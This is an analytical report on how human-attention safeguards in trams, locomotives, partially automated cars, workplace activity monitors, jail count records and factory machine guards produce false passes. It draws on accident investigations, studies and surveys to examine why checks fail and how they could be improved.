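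The driver was probably not asleep. He was well rested, and the approach to the stop is visually distinctive and requires frequent control movements. RAIB suspected either a medical event, perhaps a kind of migraine or seizure, or a loss of focus on the driving. But the case shows a weakness in task-linked signals, which might otherwise seem to solve the problem of drivers pressing a button while drowsy. Four of his actions came within about 17 seconds, so a timer that restarted with each one would not have run out. Unlike at Hoxie, where an automatic horn produced the misleading signals, the driver produced them himself by doing parts of his job properly.

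The driver's first clear memory afterwards was of a passenger calling on the emergency intercom to ask why the tram had not stopped. The recorder logged larger lever movements a few seconds after that conversation. One case cannot show that the call roused him, since he may have been recovering anyway. But the call was the only signal in that minute that required a response he had not given hundreds of times before.

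British tramways have nevertheless mainly favored vigilance devices. The industry's safety body concluded that a well-adjusted device, with several regular inputs and a link to the brakes, was the most reliable way to deal with inattentive tram drivers. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2023) describes what each network had fitted or planned by March 2023.

| Tramway | Check on the driver | Automatic control of speed |
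|---|---|---|
| Croydon | Eye-closure alarm, not linked to the brakes | Working at 13 places |
| West Midlands | Vigilance device, without multiple inputs | Reported as implemented |
| Blackpool | Vigilance device, more inputs under consideration | Planned within 15 months |
| Edinburgh | Vigilance device | Due by October 2023 |
| Nottingham | Vigilance device on one tram, the rest due by January 2024 | Due by January 2024 |
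| Sheffield | Vigilance device, interval to fall from 60 to 30 seconds | Due by April 2024 |
| Manchester | Vigilance device due by December 2024 | Due by December 2024 |

Manchester came last, nearly four years after its near miss, by which time the regulator had served formal improvement notices on the network's owner. Sheffield's change of interval makes a practical difference. A 60-second timer could have stayed silent throughout the 49 quiet seconds before the Sandilands curve, whereas a 30-second timer would have prompted an inactive driver in the tunnels.

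### Would random timing or harder questions help?

Making the timing of SIFA's prompts unpredictable would do little by itself to stop drivers who could pass the check by rhythm, because a driver who releases the control every 10 to 20 seconds never waits for the lamp. The device would also have to accept only releases that follow a prompt, so that a sleeper's rhythm would no longer be enough. Alert drivers would then be interrupted more often, because they could no longer avoid the prompts by acting early.

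Random timing also doesn't prevent the reflex that worried investigators after Sugar Valley. A flickering light is just as familiar when it comes at an unexpected moment, and the correct response is still to press the same button. Ruling out a reflex requires changing the content of the prompt too. A challenge-and-response check does this by sending a new, unpredictable question each time and accepting only an answer to that question. A dozing engineer should find this harder to pass, though the four students are weak evidence for how much harder.

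Neither remedy works well against very short lapses. A microsleep typically lasts between 5 and 15 seconds, according to RAIB. If a device gives one prompt a minute, at a random moment, the chance that a prompt falls within a ten-second microsleep is about one in six. Three prompts a minute would raise the chance to nearly one in two, but the driver would have to answer 1,440 prompts in an eight-hour shift. Even if a prompt did fall within the microsleep, the driver might wake up in time to answer it and pass.

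Each question also takes attention away from the track. If reading and answering one took three seconds (an invented figure), a tram at 80 km/h would travel 67 metres in that time, further than the distance left when the Sandilands driver braked. Croydon's operator fitted an in-cab display that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit, but decided against also showing alerts about hazards ahead because drivers might look at the screen instead of the tramway. A designer could hold questions back at busy places such as junctions and platforms, but the Manchester driver lost awareness at such a place.

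Another way to limit the disruption is to interrupt only drivers who already show some sign of drowsiness. Aboukhalil simulated a locomotive with two detectors, one tracking the engineer's control movements and the other his eyelids, and an alarm that sounded only when both indicated a problem. Compared with single detectors, the pair cut false alarms by about a factor of ten and missed only a few percent more cases of drowsiness. Those figures come from a computer model of engineers and their equipment, and he proposed building a prototype next and testing it in a simulator.

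## What happens when something else sends the signal?

At Hoxie, Arkansas, an automatic horn reset the alerter on a southbound Union Pacific freight train, so the engineer did not have to press the reset button. At 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, the train passed a stop signal at 45 mph and hit a northbound train head-on where a single track divides into two. The southbound engineer and conductor died, and both members of the northbound crew were seriously injured.

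### A horn that counted as a hand

American trains must sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one at public road crossings. The engineer can hold a lever for each blast or use a horn sequencer, which repeats the pattern automatically. ISHN explains that one press of a foot pedal starts the sequencer and another stops it.

Using the horn restarts the alerter's timer, as does using the throttle or brakes. This is a sensible test of attention as long as the engineer has to work the lever for each blast. But on the type of locomotive that led the southbound train, the factory had wired the sequencer so that its automatic blasts restarted the timer too. A single press could then keep the alerter quiet for as long as the horn sounded. The fault was in the connection between the sequencer, which made a frequent task easier for engineers, and the alerter, which responded to the horn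 as its designers had intended.

The crash destroyed the lead locomotive's data recorder, so investigators reconstructed the last minutes from a recorder and a camera on the second locomotive. The Federal Railroad Administration published the main times in 2015. The two times marked "about" are estimates based on the agency's milepost figures and an assumed steady speed of 45 mph.

| Time before impact | Event |
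|---|---|
| 4 min 53 s | The horn sequencer starts |
| Between then and the yellow signal | The engineer changes the throttle once |
| About 1 min 36 s | The train passes a yellow signal, an instruction to prepare to stop |
| About 1 min | The train passes the road crossing at Hickory |
| 44 s | Someone switches the sequencer off |
| 0 | The trains collide |

The sequencer ran for 4 minutes 6 seconds. At 45 mph the alerter allowed 53 seconds without an action, so after the horn stopped the train had too little time left for an alarm to sound. (The published figures don't quite add up, since they leave 47 seconds after the horn stopped rather than 44, but either interval is too short.)

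### Would an alarm have saved the train?

If the alerter had been wired correctly, the press that started the horn would have restarted the timer, but the automatic blasts would not have. With no further action, the timer would have run out 53 seconds later, four minutes before impact. The throttle change could have delayed the first alarm by at most about another 53 seconds, because it would have had to happen before the timer ran out. So unless the engineer was also pressing the reset button, an alarm would have sounded roughly three minutes or more before impact, with about two miles still to run.

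If nobody had responded, this locomotive's brakes would have come on after ten seconds of lights and another ten of lights and sound, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016).

The regulator did not conclude that the wiring caused the two deaths, although the case for it looks strong. It identified two intervals in which the alerter could have sounded and then braked the train, but wrote that it "cannot determine" whether this would have prevented the collision. One reason for caution is that the recorder was lost, and the surviving evidence could not rule out that the engineer had been resetting the alerter by hand.

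Another is that he might have been awake for the early alarm, answered it, and then fallen asleep. If his last real action came just before the yellow signal, the final countdown would have ended about 43 seconds before impact, probably too late to stop a train weighing 7,241 tons. He might also have answered an alarm by reflex while asleep. Somebody switched off the horn 44 seconds before the crash, and the board's medical officer compared this to hitting the snooze button on an alarm clock, according to AP's *NTSB*, a news report on the safety board's December 2016 meeting.

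At that meeting the board went further than the regulator had. NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* gives the probable cause as the crew falling asleep, and lists the sequencer among the contributing factors because it "negated the operation" of the alerter. AP reported that a working alerter would have warned the crew at least three times, whereas the regulator had counted two intervals. Both counts may be correct, since a long interval can include more than one warning.

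The regulator's statement and the board's are compatible too. To call the sequencer a contributing factor, the board only had to find that it disabled a safeguard that might well have helped, not that the alarm would have worked. The regulator also wrote a year earlier, based on preliminary findings, and explicitly declined to attribute a cause.

The two agencies disagreed, however, about fatigue. The board blamed fatigue caused by the engineer's inadequately treated sleep apnoea (a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep), the conductor's irregular schedule and the hour of the night. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* concluded that fatigue was "not probable" for either man. It relied on software that scores a person's alertness from their work history and, where available, information about their sleep. Without sleep information, the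 software uses default settings, as it presumably did here because both men had died. The engineer had enough hours off duty, but his roster does not show how well he slept in them. The board's explanation is more convincing because it takes his sleep apnoea into account and fits the fact that the crew passed three restrictive signals and did not answer a routine radio call from another train.

The same accident report found no issues with the locomotives. That was probably true mechanically, since the factory wiring was unchanged.

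The board was much more confident about positive train control, which stops a train automatically when the crew fail to, and found that a functioning system "would have prevented this accident". That claim is easier to defend because the system relies on the train's position and the signals ahead, not on the crew. One of the four board members voted against the findings because she thought they gave too little prominence to the missing system, even though the board had been calling for a form of it since 1970. At the time, most railroads had until December 2018 to install it, and many crews still depended on the alerter in the meantime.

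### Only direct action counts

American rules now forbid Hoxie-type wiring. The text on FindLaw refers to movement of the horn handle, not the sound of the horn, and the regulator reads the rule as requiring direct action by the engineer. With a sequencer, the engineer causes only the first blast, so the later ones must not count as the engineer's action.

The regulator had adopted this rule in 2012, two years before the collision. Locomotives entering service from June 2013 had to comply immediately, but older ones had until January 2017. The series involved at Hoxie was more than 20 years old, so its wiring did not violate any alerter regulation at the time. Union Pacific modified all 40 locomotives. The regulator knew of no others with the fault, but asked every freight railroad to check for any system that reset the alerter by itself. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* gives the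 regulator's inspectors guidance on enforcing the requirement.

The rule works by moving the alerter's sensor from the horn circuit to the lever. A sensor on the circuit detects the horn sounding for any reason, while one on the lever detects only that something has moved the lever, and in a locomotive cab that is nearly always a person. Moving the sensor costs little and, unlike adding a mental task or more frequent prompts, doesn't change the engineer's work.

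The rule does nothing about reflex responses, since a sleeping engineer's hand on the lever is still direct action.

Routine testing could easily miss this sort of fault. Before a locomotive leads a train out, the rule requires the crew to let the timer run out and confirm that the brakes apply. A locomotive with the Hoxie wiring would pass as long as nobody sounded the horn during the test. To find the fault, a tester would have to start the sequencer, touch nothing else and see whether the alarm still came. After the accident, the regulator tested another locomotive of the series for this fault and confirmed that each automatic blast reset the timer.

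### Keystrokes without work

The substitution at Hoxie was accidental, but people also arrange it on purpose. In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees of its wealth- and investment-management unit. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024) quotes the reason given in disclosures to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers: "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work".

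Here the signal was typing, which stood for work. It is less clear how the fake activity was discovered. The disclosures mention a review of allegations, but Pringle (2024) points out in *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees* that they do not explain how the employees simulated the activity or how long they went undetected.

A British police case is better documented. HR Grapevine's *Ex-detective caught faking work by 'key jamming' while WFH* (2025) reports on the misconduct hearing of a former Durham detective who held down a key to make his laptop appear to be in use. He did this on 38 occasions over 12 days, for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in. He had resigned before the hearing, which found that the force would otherwise have dismissed him. The College of Policing's *Barred list details* records the same finding.

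The investigators found him out by checking which keys his laptop had logged. Between 10:28 and 11:56 one morning, the only input was about 30 presses of the H key followed by more than 16,000 of the I key, or roughly three a second for an hour and a half. No police work involves typing a single letter for that long, but a monitor that recorded only whether the keyboard was active would have counted the whole period as work.

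Other forces have looked for the same pattern. In October 2025 Greater Manchester Police announced misconduct investigations into 26 officers, staff and contractors after searching its devices for abnormal keystrokes. The force suggested that an object left on a keyboard could produce them, and it had not yet established who, if anyone, had produced them deliberately.

These searches catch repetition, so the known cases are probably the crudest, and they don't show how many people imitate work more convincingly. Activity monitoring can also make honest staff look idle, which gives them a reason to resent it. A detective who spends an hour reading a witness statement, for example, types nothing. Finished work would give a supervisor better evidence than either kind of log, though it would arrive later and take longer to judge.

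### Count slips without counts

The Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in Manhattan, used paperwork as its signal. According to *Correctional Officers Charged With Falsifying Records*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, two officers had to count the prisoners in each unit at set times and record the result on a count slip. In the special housing unit, which held prisoners apart from the rest, officers also had to walk round every 30 minutes to check that every prisoner was alive and in his cell, and log each round on a form. Managers who never visited the unit had only these forms to show them whether officers had made the rounds.

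The Justice Department's inspector general found that on 9 August 2019, staff made no counts in the unit after 4 p.m. and no rounds after about 10:40 p.m., and that they falsified the slips and round sheets to hide this (DOJ OIG, 2023). At about 6:30 the next morning, officers found Jeffrey Epstein, a prisoner awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges, dead by suicide in his cell. By then staff had missed about 15 consecutive rounds.

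Prosecutors charged two officers with making false records. They alleged that the pair spent much of the night at their desk, browsing the internet, or moving about the unit's common area. Epstein's cell was the closest to that desk. The court dismissed the charges after both officers complied with deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors drop a case if the defendant meets set conditions.

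Epstein's death exposed the gap, and video helped prove it. Nearly all the cameras in and around the unit had stopped recording in late July, though they still sent live pictures to monitoring stations. But prosecutors had enough footage to state that nobody had entered the area where he was held. The inspector general also found that other employees had created false records on earlier dates. Those slips would have looked the same as accurate ones to anyone who read them at the time.

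Requiring two officers for each count may not prevent this, because two people can sign a slip at a desk as easily as one. The second signature would add evidence only if the second officer were likely to refuse to sign for a count that wasn't done. A colleague on the same shift has little reason to refuse, since they would then have to get up and do the count.

### Could the signal exist if the person were absent?

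These cases suggest testing any sign of life by asking whether it could exist if the person were absent. If it could, a designer needs to find out what else might produce it, and how often.

| Signal | Could it exist if the person were absent? |
|---|---|
| Pedal held down | Yes, if a flagstick or weight holds it |
| Automatic horn blast | Yes, after a single press of the sequencer pedal |
| Movement of the horn lever | Not in normal running |
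| Keyboard activity | Yes, if an object rests on a key |
| Signed count slip | Yes, if the officer is absent from the cells |

The last row shows that the test has to be about absence from the task. The officers in Manhattan were in the building, at their posts, and each signature needed a person to write it, but they were absent from the corridor outside the cells, where they should have done the counting. Likewise, the Durham detective may have been sitting beside his laptop all morning. Before applying the test, a designer has to decide where and how somebody doing the task would leave a trace.

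At the jail, officers would have found it harder to fake checks from a desk if they had needed to press a button at the far end of the corridor instead of filling in a form. Pressing the button would at least have taken them past the cells, though they might not have looked into any. Passing the absence test is therefore only a minimum requirement, because a person can be present without paying attention. The tram driver in Manchester who lost awareness for almost a minute was present throughout, and his hand produced every signal.

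Machines can fail the test with no person involved, as when a failed program keeps resetting its own watchdog timer. A signal that passes today may also fail after an upgrade, as the horn did. If a railroad let software move the throttle, throttle movements would no longer show that the engineer was alert, unless the alerter could distinguish the engineer's movements from the software's. Somebody therefore has to repeat the test whenever a task that supplies the signal is automated, even when the change looks like a convenience unrelated to safety.

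## Do attention checks in cars keep drivers attentive?

Keeping an ordinary car in its lane takes constant small movements of the wheel, so the driver produces a task-linked signal almost continuously. Partial automation removes most of that signal by steering within the lane, holding a set speed and slowing down behind other vehicles. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so carmakers have added a separate check on the driver.

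Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so cars have to infer attention from behaviour. Some measure turning force on the steering wheel, some have a touch sensor in the wheel, and some use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes.

If the expected behaviour stops, the car issues reminders that become harder to ignore, usually starting with a message on a screen and later adding sounds or vibrations. Starting gently annoys drivers less and makes them less likely to swerve or brake hard because they were startled. If the driver still does nothing, some cars stay in their lane and slow to a crawl or stop. Some also lock the driver out of the automation afterwards, for a set time or until the next journey.

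### A month with Autopilot

Mueller's team came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour's instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Cameras filmed the driver, the car's screen and the road ahead. For every reminder, trained annotators coded frame by frame what the driver's hands and eyes were doing, from ten seconds before the reminder started to ten seconds after it ended.

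Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, then checked the driver only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. The first reminder was silent and appeared on the central screen as a small picture of grey hands on a wheel, with a flashing blue light and a message telling the driver to turn the wheel slightly. Within about 15 seconds, the hands turned red and one tone sounded, then two. Finally, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the trip. The driver could end the sequence earlier by nudging the wheel, turning a small dial on it or pressing a stalk.

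The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Drivers responded to 98% of them during the silent stage, typically within about three seconds. They usually nudged the wheel, and 126 times they did it with a knee or another part of the body. Only 72 reminders escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. The researchers had expected few or no lockouts. One driver had 12 of them, and three others had the remaining four.

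The sensor was often wrong about where the driver's hands were. In 52% of the silent reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough to register. The same was true at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which annotators could see the hands. These drivers were obeying the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel, though they weren't necessarily watching the road. The experience probably taught them that they had to nudge the wheel because holding it wasn't enough.

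The reminder also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a silent reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards.

### Learning the timing

The pattern of reminders changed over the month. The rates in this table are the researchers' estimates, which allow for differences between drivers.

| Week | Silent reminders that went no further, per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
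|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of silent reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers' behaviour around the silent reminders also got worse. They spent 33 percentage points more of the time with no hands on the wheel, and 9 points more on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone or eating.

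Drivers also spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking away from both the road and the screen, but 8 points less looking at the screen, so the time they spent watching the road can hardly have changed. Looking at a phone in the lap is presumably worse than looking at the car's speed on the screen, but Tesla's screen also shows entertainment, and the annotators could not tell whether a driver was looking at that or at the speed.

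Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put them back in both the first week and the fourth. But once the reminder ended, they took their hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the reminder sequence and its timing, which let them find "windows of opportunity" for other activities. The Tesla drivers' behaviour changed noticeably after a week, whereas German locomotive drivers had developed a rhythm for their vigilance device over years of practice.

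The share of reminders that escalated fell from 4.6% in the first week to 0.8% in the fourth. This doesn't necessarily mean drivers became more attentive, because a reminder escalates only if the driver fails to respond during the silent stage. A driver who reads a message for 20 seconds after a reminder appears causes an escalation, while one who reads for several minutes but nudges the wheel three seconds into each reminder does not. A driver who learned to move the wheel before each reminder was due would leave no record at all, just like a driver who never looked away.

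Drivers' behaviour in the fourth week may still have been safer than in the first. The risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away, so replacing a few very long lapses with many short ones might save lives. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) acknowledges this, but adds that lapses can become so frequent that the attentive moments between them are of little benefit. The study cannot show which effect was larger, because it examined behaviour only around the reminders and did not assess what the lapses led to. The fall in escalations is good evidence that drivers learned to avoid them, but much weaker evidence that they watched the road.

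### The case for stricter checks

Mueller and colleagues take some hope from the same results, because if people learn a safeguard's rules within about a week, they should learn better habits from a safeguard with better rules. Lockouts, the harshest penalty, became rarer over the month, and the driver with 12 of them grew quicker to respond. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if drivers learn that paying attention "means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that.

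The researchers suggest starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster and taking account of how often a driver has already needed them, and they call for more testing of these ideas. Slowing the car may not be enough on its own, since three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. They may also have tried because they had not understood the lockout message.

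Drivers might tolerate a stricter system better than carmakers fear. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users of three partial automation systems. Most of those who had received reminders found them helpful. After the researchers explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents also said that lockouts would make them feel safer. Even so, 42% of the Autopilot users were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

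The hopeful reading depends on a small and uneven sample. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and one person produced most of the lockouts. All 14 drivers were new to both the car and the system, so confusion may have caused some of the first-week escalations. The annotators had no usable eye data for 42 of the 72 escalations because of dark glasses and poor light. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, and Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor these drivers. A month is also too short to show whether their habits had settled.

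A companion study suggests that the problem extends beyond Tesla. According to IIHS, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks, and they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with its partial automation on than off. The researchers split them into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the project. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which drove after an update to the attention reminders, did not become more distracted over the month, but it was still distracted for more than 30% of the time it drove with the automation on. It also did more motorway driving than the first two groups, so the researchers could not attribute the difference to the update.

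### Tesla's recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, and some of its evidence came from false passes, in which drivers satisfied the attention check and crashed anyway. Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* reprints NHTSA's account of crashes at roadside emergency scenes. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision.

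In July 2023 NHTSA wrote to Tesla about a setting that weakened the check further by letting drivers use Autopilot "for extended periods" without a prompt to turn the wheel, according to Autobody News' *Tesla Receives Special Order from NHTSA Regarding Autopilot Probe*. By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). In its closing statement, NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a "weak driver engagement system" with automation that permitted too much.

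Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023 to update their software remotely. The update enlarged the reminders on some models and moved them higher on the screen. It made the checks stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and near traffic controls on roads other than motorways. It also suspended drivers from using Autopilot for a week if their inattention repeatedly forced it off.

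Four months later NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. That number proves little without the distance driven, and six of the crashes involved skids or spins on slippery roads, where attention may have mattered less. A laboratory test gives more direct evidence about the check itself. Testers covered the camera in an updated car and could find no difference from the old software in when the warnings began. One part of the update, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on and off, was optional, and drivers could change the setting while driving.

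By January 2026 about 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and does not measure whether drivers paid more attention.

NHTSA has also written to Tesla about a function in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires supervision. NHTSA feared that the function would encourage drowsy or impaired drivers to switch the automation on. Such drivers may feel safer letting the car steer, but they aren't alert enough to supervise it.

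A sensor that measures force on the steering wheel can also be fooled by force that doesn't come from a driver. In 2018 NHTSA ordered a distributor to stop US sales of a product sold as a way to silence Autopilot's reminders. IIHS now includes resistance to this kind of manipulation in its ratings of partial automation. Banning a product doesn't fix the sensor, which is one argument for checking the driver's eyes instead.

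### Glances that reset the timer

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads while a camera on the steering column monitors where they look. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which that check failed to keep a driver attentive.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary car at almost 75 mph (120 km/h), killing its driver. The Ford's monitoring system had recorded the direction of its driver's gaze for the last five seconds:

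| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Infotainment screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Infotainment screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Infotainment screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

The system was set to warn drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and each glance at the road restarted the count. The driver watched the road for one second out of five, never long enough to recognise the stopped car, but the system counted him as attentive. Like the nudge in a Tesla, the glance reset the timer without showing that the driver had registered what was on the road.

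The second crash exposed a different weakness. On 3 March 2024, in Philadelphia, a Ford using BlueCruise at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The monitoring system recorded the Ford's driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. But an image from the camera showed her holding a rectangular object, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in a similar car with a phone, and the system consistently recorded a gaze at the phone as a gaze at the windscreen. The camera pointed at the driver's face, so it could not see what was between her and the road.

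The NTSB found that the driver had probably been using a phone. She was also impaired and speeding, so a better camera might not have prevented the crash. Ford said in a statement quoted by Shepardson for Reuters that alcohol had impaired the driver in one of the crashes, and that the company would give the recommendations "serious consideration".

Both weaknesses have known remedies. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, requires more of a monitoring system before it will award its top rating. NTSB compared those requirements with the Ford system:

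| Situation | Ford system in these crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset that count | No such count; 0.2 seconds reset the only timer | 2 seconds |
| Phone held high on the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

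In San Antonio, the driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met the European criteria would probably have warned him about his repeated glances. It is less certain that the warning would have helped, since he had already received two, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. As with Autopilot, a driver can respond promptly to each warning and then go back to what he was doing. Requiring him to look at the road for longer makes that harder, but he could learn to do that too.

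The law differs between Europe and the United States. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The warnings must work in manual driving and under partial automation. In March 2026 the United States still had no performance standard for monitoring drivers, although NHTSA had presented early results from its research in November 2025. NTSB urged NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and warn drivers in time to limit how long they look away.

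### When the camera loses the driver

A camera also has to keep the person in view, which is harder in a locomotive than in a car because engineers can stand up and walk around. In the simulator trial by Dunn and colleagues, the fixed camera lost track of tired engineers as they moved, and the longest period of poor head tracking was 267 seconds. At the trial's normal speed of 80 mph, a train would travel almost six miles in that time.

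A missing face could mean that the engineer had stood up, left the cab or collapsed out of view. Dunn and colleagues note that the camera system alone could not tell these cases apart at the time. A dead-man control treats a missing signal as an emergency, but a camera that did the same would cause many false stops. If the simulator had braked after a minute of poor head tracking, it would have stopped five of the nine engineers at least once, though nobody had collapsed. Ignoring such gaps would avoid those stops, but a collapsed engineer would go undetected. Croydon's tram operators avoided false stops by leaving their eye cameras unconnected to the brakes.

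The measurements could also be wrong when the equipment had a person in view. The eye-tracking glasses recorded one engineer's eyes as closed for more than three minutes, but the video showed that they weren't. The glasses had probably moved. The fixed camera logged 64 periods of more than ten seconds in which an engineer appeared not to be watching the track. Of these, 58 came from the five people wearing the glasses, and the two devices seem to have interfered with each other. Several engineers said afterwards that they had struggled to stay focused, so some of the inattention was probably real, but the data were too poor to show how much.

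Extra cameras would cover more of the cab but cost more, and they would not ease the engineers' likely worry about privacy. Dunn and colleagues warn that people may fear punishment if a camera records them breaking a rule, and note that truck drivers have often resisted cameras for similar reasons. In their review of other technology, they mention radar, which can detect breathing and heartbeat through clothing without filming anyone, but they did not test it. Slower breathing can indicate drowsiness, but it would not reveal that a wide-awake engineer was reading a phone.

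A camera could also sound an alarm in the cab without storing any data. Drivers would no longer fear a manager reviewing the recording, but investigators would lose evidence like the five seconds of gaze data from San Antonio.

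## How often are machine safeguards bypassed, and why?

The drivers who learned the timing of Autopilot's reminders left the check running and kept satisfying it, but factory workers can often disable a check. If something other than the closing guard operates an interlock's switch, the machine runs with the guard open while its controls register the guard as closed.

This kind of false pass can last for years. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a case in which a machinist almost lost a finger while clearing swarf (metal shavings) from a milling machine. An inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the door switch had been out of action for at least two years.

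German accident statistics do not record bypassed safeguards separately, so the best-known figures come from two surveys of people who work in safety.

### What the safety specialists estimated

The first survey, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), is based on 940 questionnaires. About 65% came from company safety specialists and accident insurers' inspectors, and the rest from other people attending safety courses. On average, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed just under 37% of protective devices, permanently or at times.

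The figure is an average of expert judgements. The researchers used a questionnaire, available from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, to ask what percentage of devices were bypassed "in your opinion". Company safety specialists estimated just under a third, which was lower than the average for the whole group. A real count would have meant visiting about 133,000 metalworking firms, which the researchers considered unaffordable.

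The team also studied 202 machines in detail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often guards are bypassed either. Inspectors filled in a form only after they had found a bypass or an employee had pointed one out, so all 202 had a bypass. The forms are useful evidence of how and why people bypass guards.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* presents the second survey, which drew 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people already concerned about bypassing may have been more likely to reply.

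| | First survey (2006) | Second survey (2020–2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Estimate | Just under 37% | 27.2% |

The two percentages are not directly comparable, so the lower one does not show that bypassing has declined. Suppose a workshop has ten machines with three guards each, and workers have bypassed one guard on six of the machines. They have bypassed 20% of the guards, but 60% of the machines have a bypass. A DGUV press release on the first survey reported that bypassing affected "at least 37%" of stationary industrial machines, although the question had been about protective devices.

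The two surveys also cover different industries. The closest comparison to the first survey is the second survey's estimate for wood and metal firms alone, which was 39.6% of machines. That could mean little has changed since 2006, or that workers now bypass a smaller share of devices. When asked about the past ten years, 57.3% of respondents thought bypassing had declined and 18.5% thought it had increased. These answers are also opinions, but they don't depend on comparing two different surveys.

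The number of injuries is even less certain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed safeguards. That figure cannot have come from the published survey alone, which asked only whether an accident or near accident had ever happened. In the first survey, respondents blamed bypassing for just under a quarter of machine accidents. That share would have meant more than 30,000 injuries a year at the accident totals of the late 1990s. Machine accidents may have become rarer since, but estimates based on expert opinion are clearly imprecise. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* refers only to "thousands" of accidents a year, and the evidence supports little more precision than that.

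### What a worker gains

When Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about motives, 43% of the answers concerned saving time, working under time pressure or raising output. They also asked about the practical benefit of the bypass on each of the 202 machines. About a quarter of the answers mentioned faster work, and a similar share mentioned a better view of the process. In just over 9% of cases, the work required the bypass.

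In the second survey, respondents most often associated bypassing with finding and clearing faults (63.3%), setting up and adjusting (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Workers can also be tempted to bypass a guard that makes cleaning awkward. These jobs often require somebody to watch a moving part closely or reach it repeatedly, but designers tend to plan guards around normal production.

Bypassing a safeguard could save time within a single job. As a rough example, if a setter needs to make 30 small corrections, and stopping the machine, opening the guard and restarting adds 40 seconds to each, the guard adds 20 minutes to the job. Bypassing a device took 12 minutes on average in the German cases. Once the safeguard is bypassed, the worker has little reason to restore it. In 69% of cases where people had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, they left it bypassed during automatic production,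 although most could have restored it quickly.

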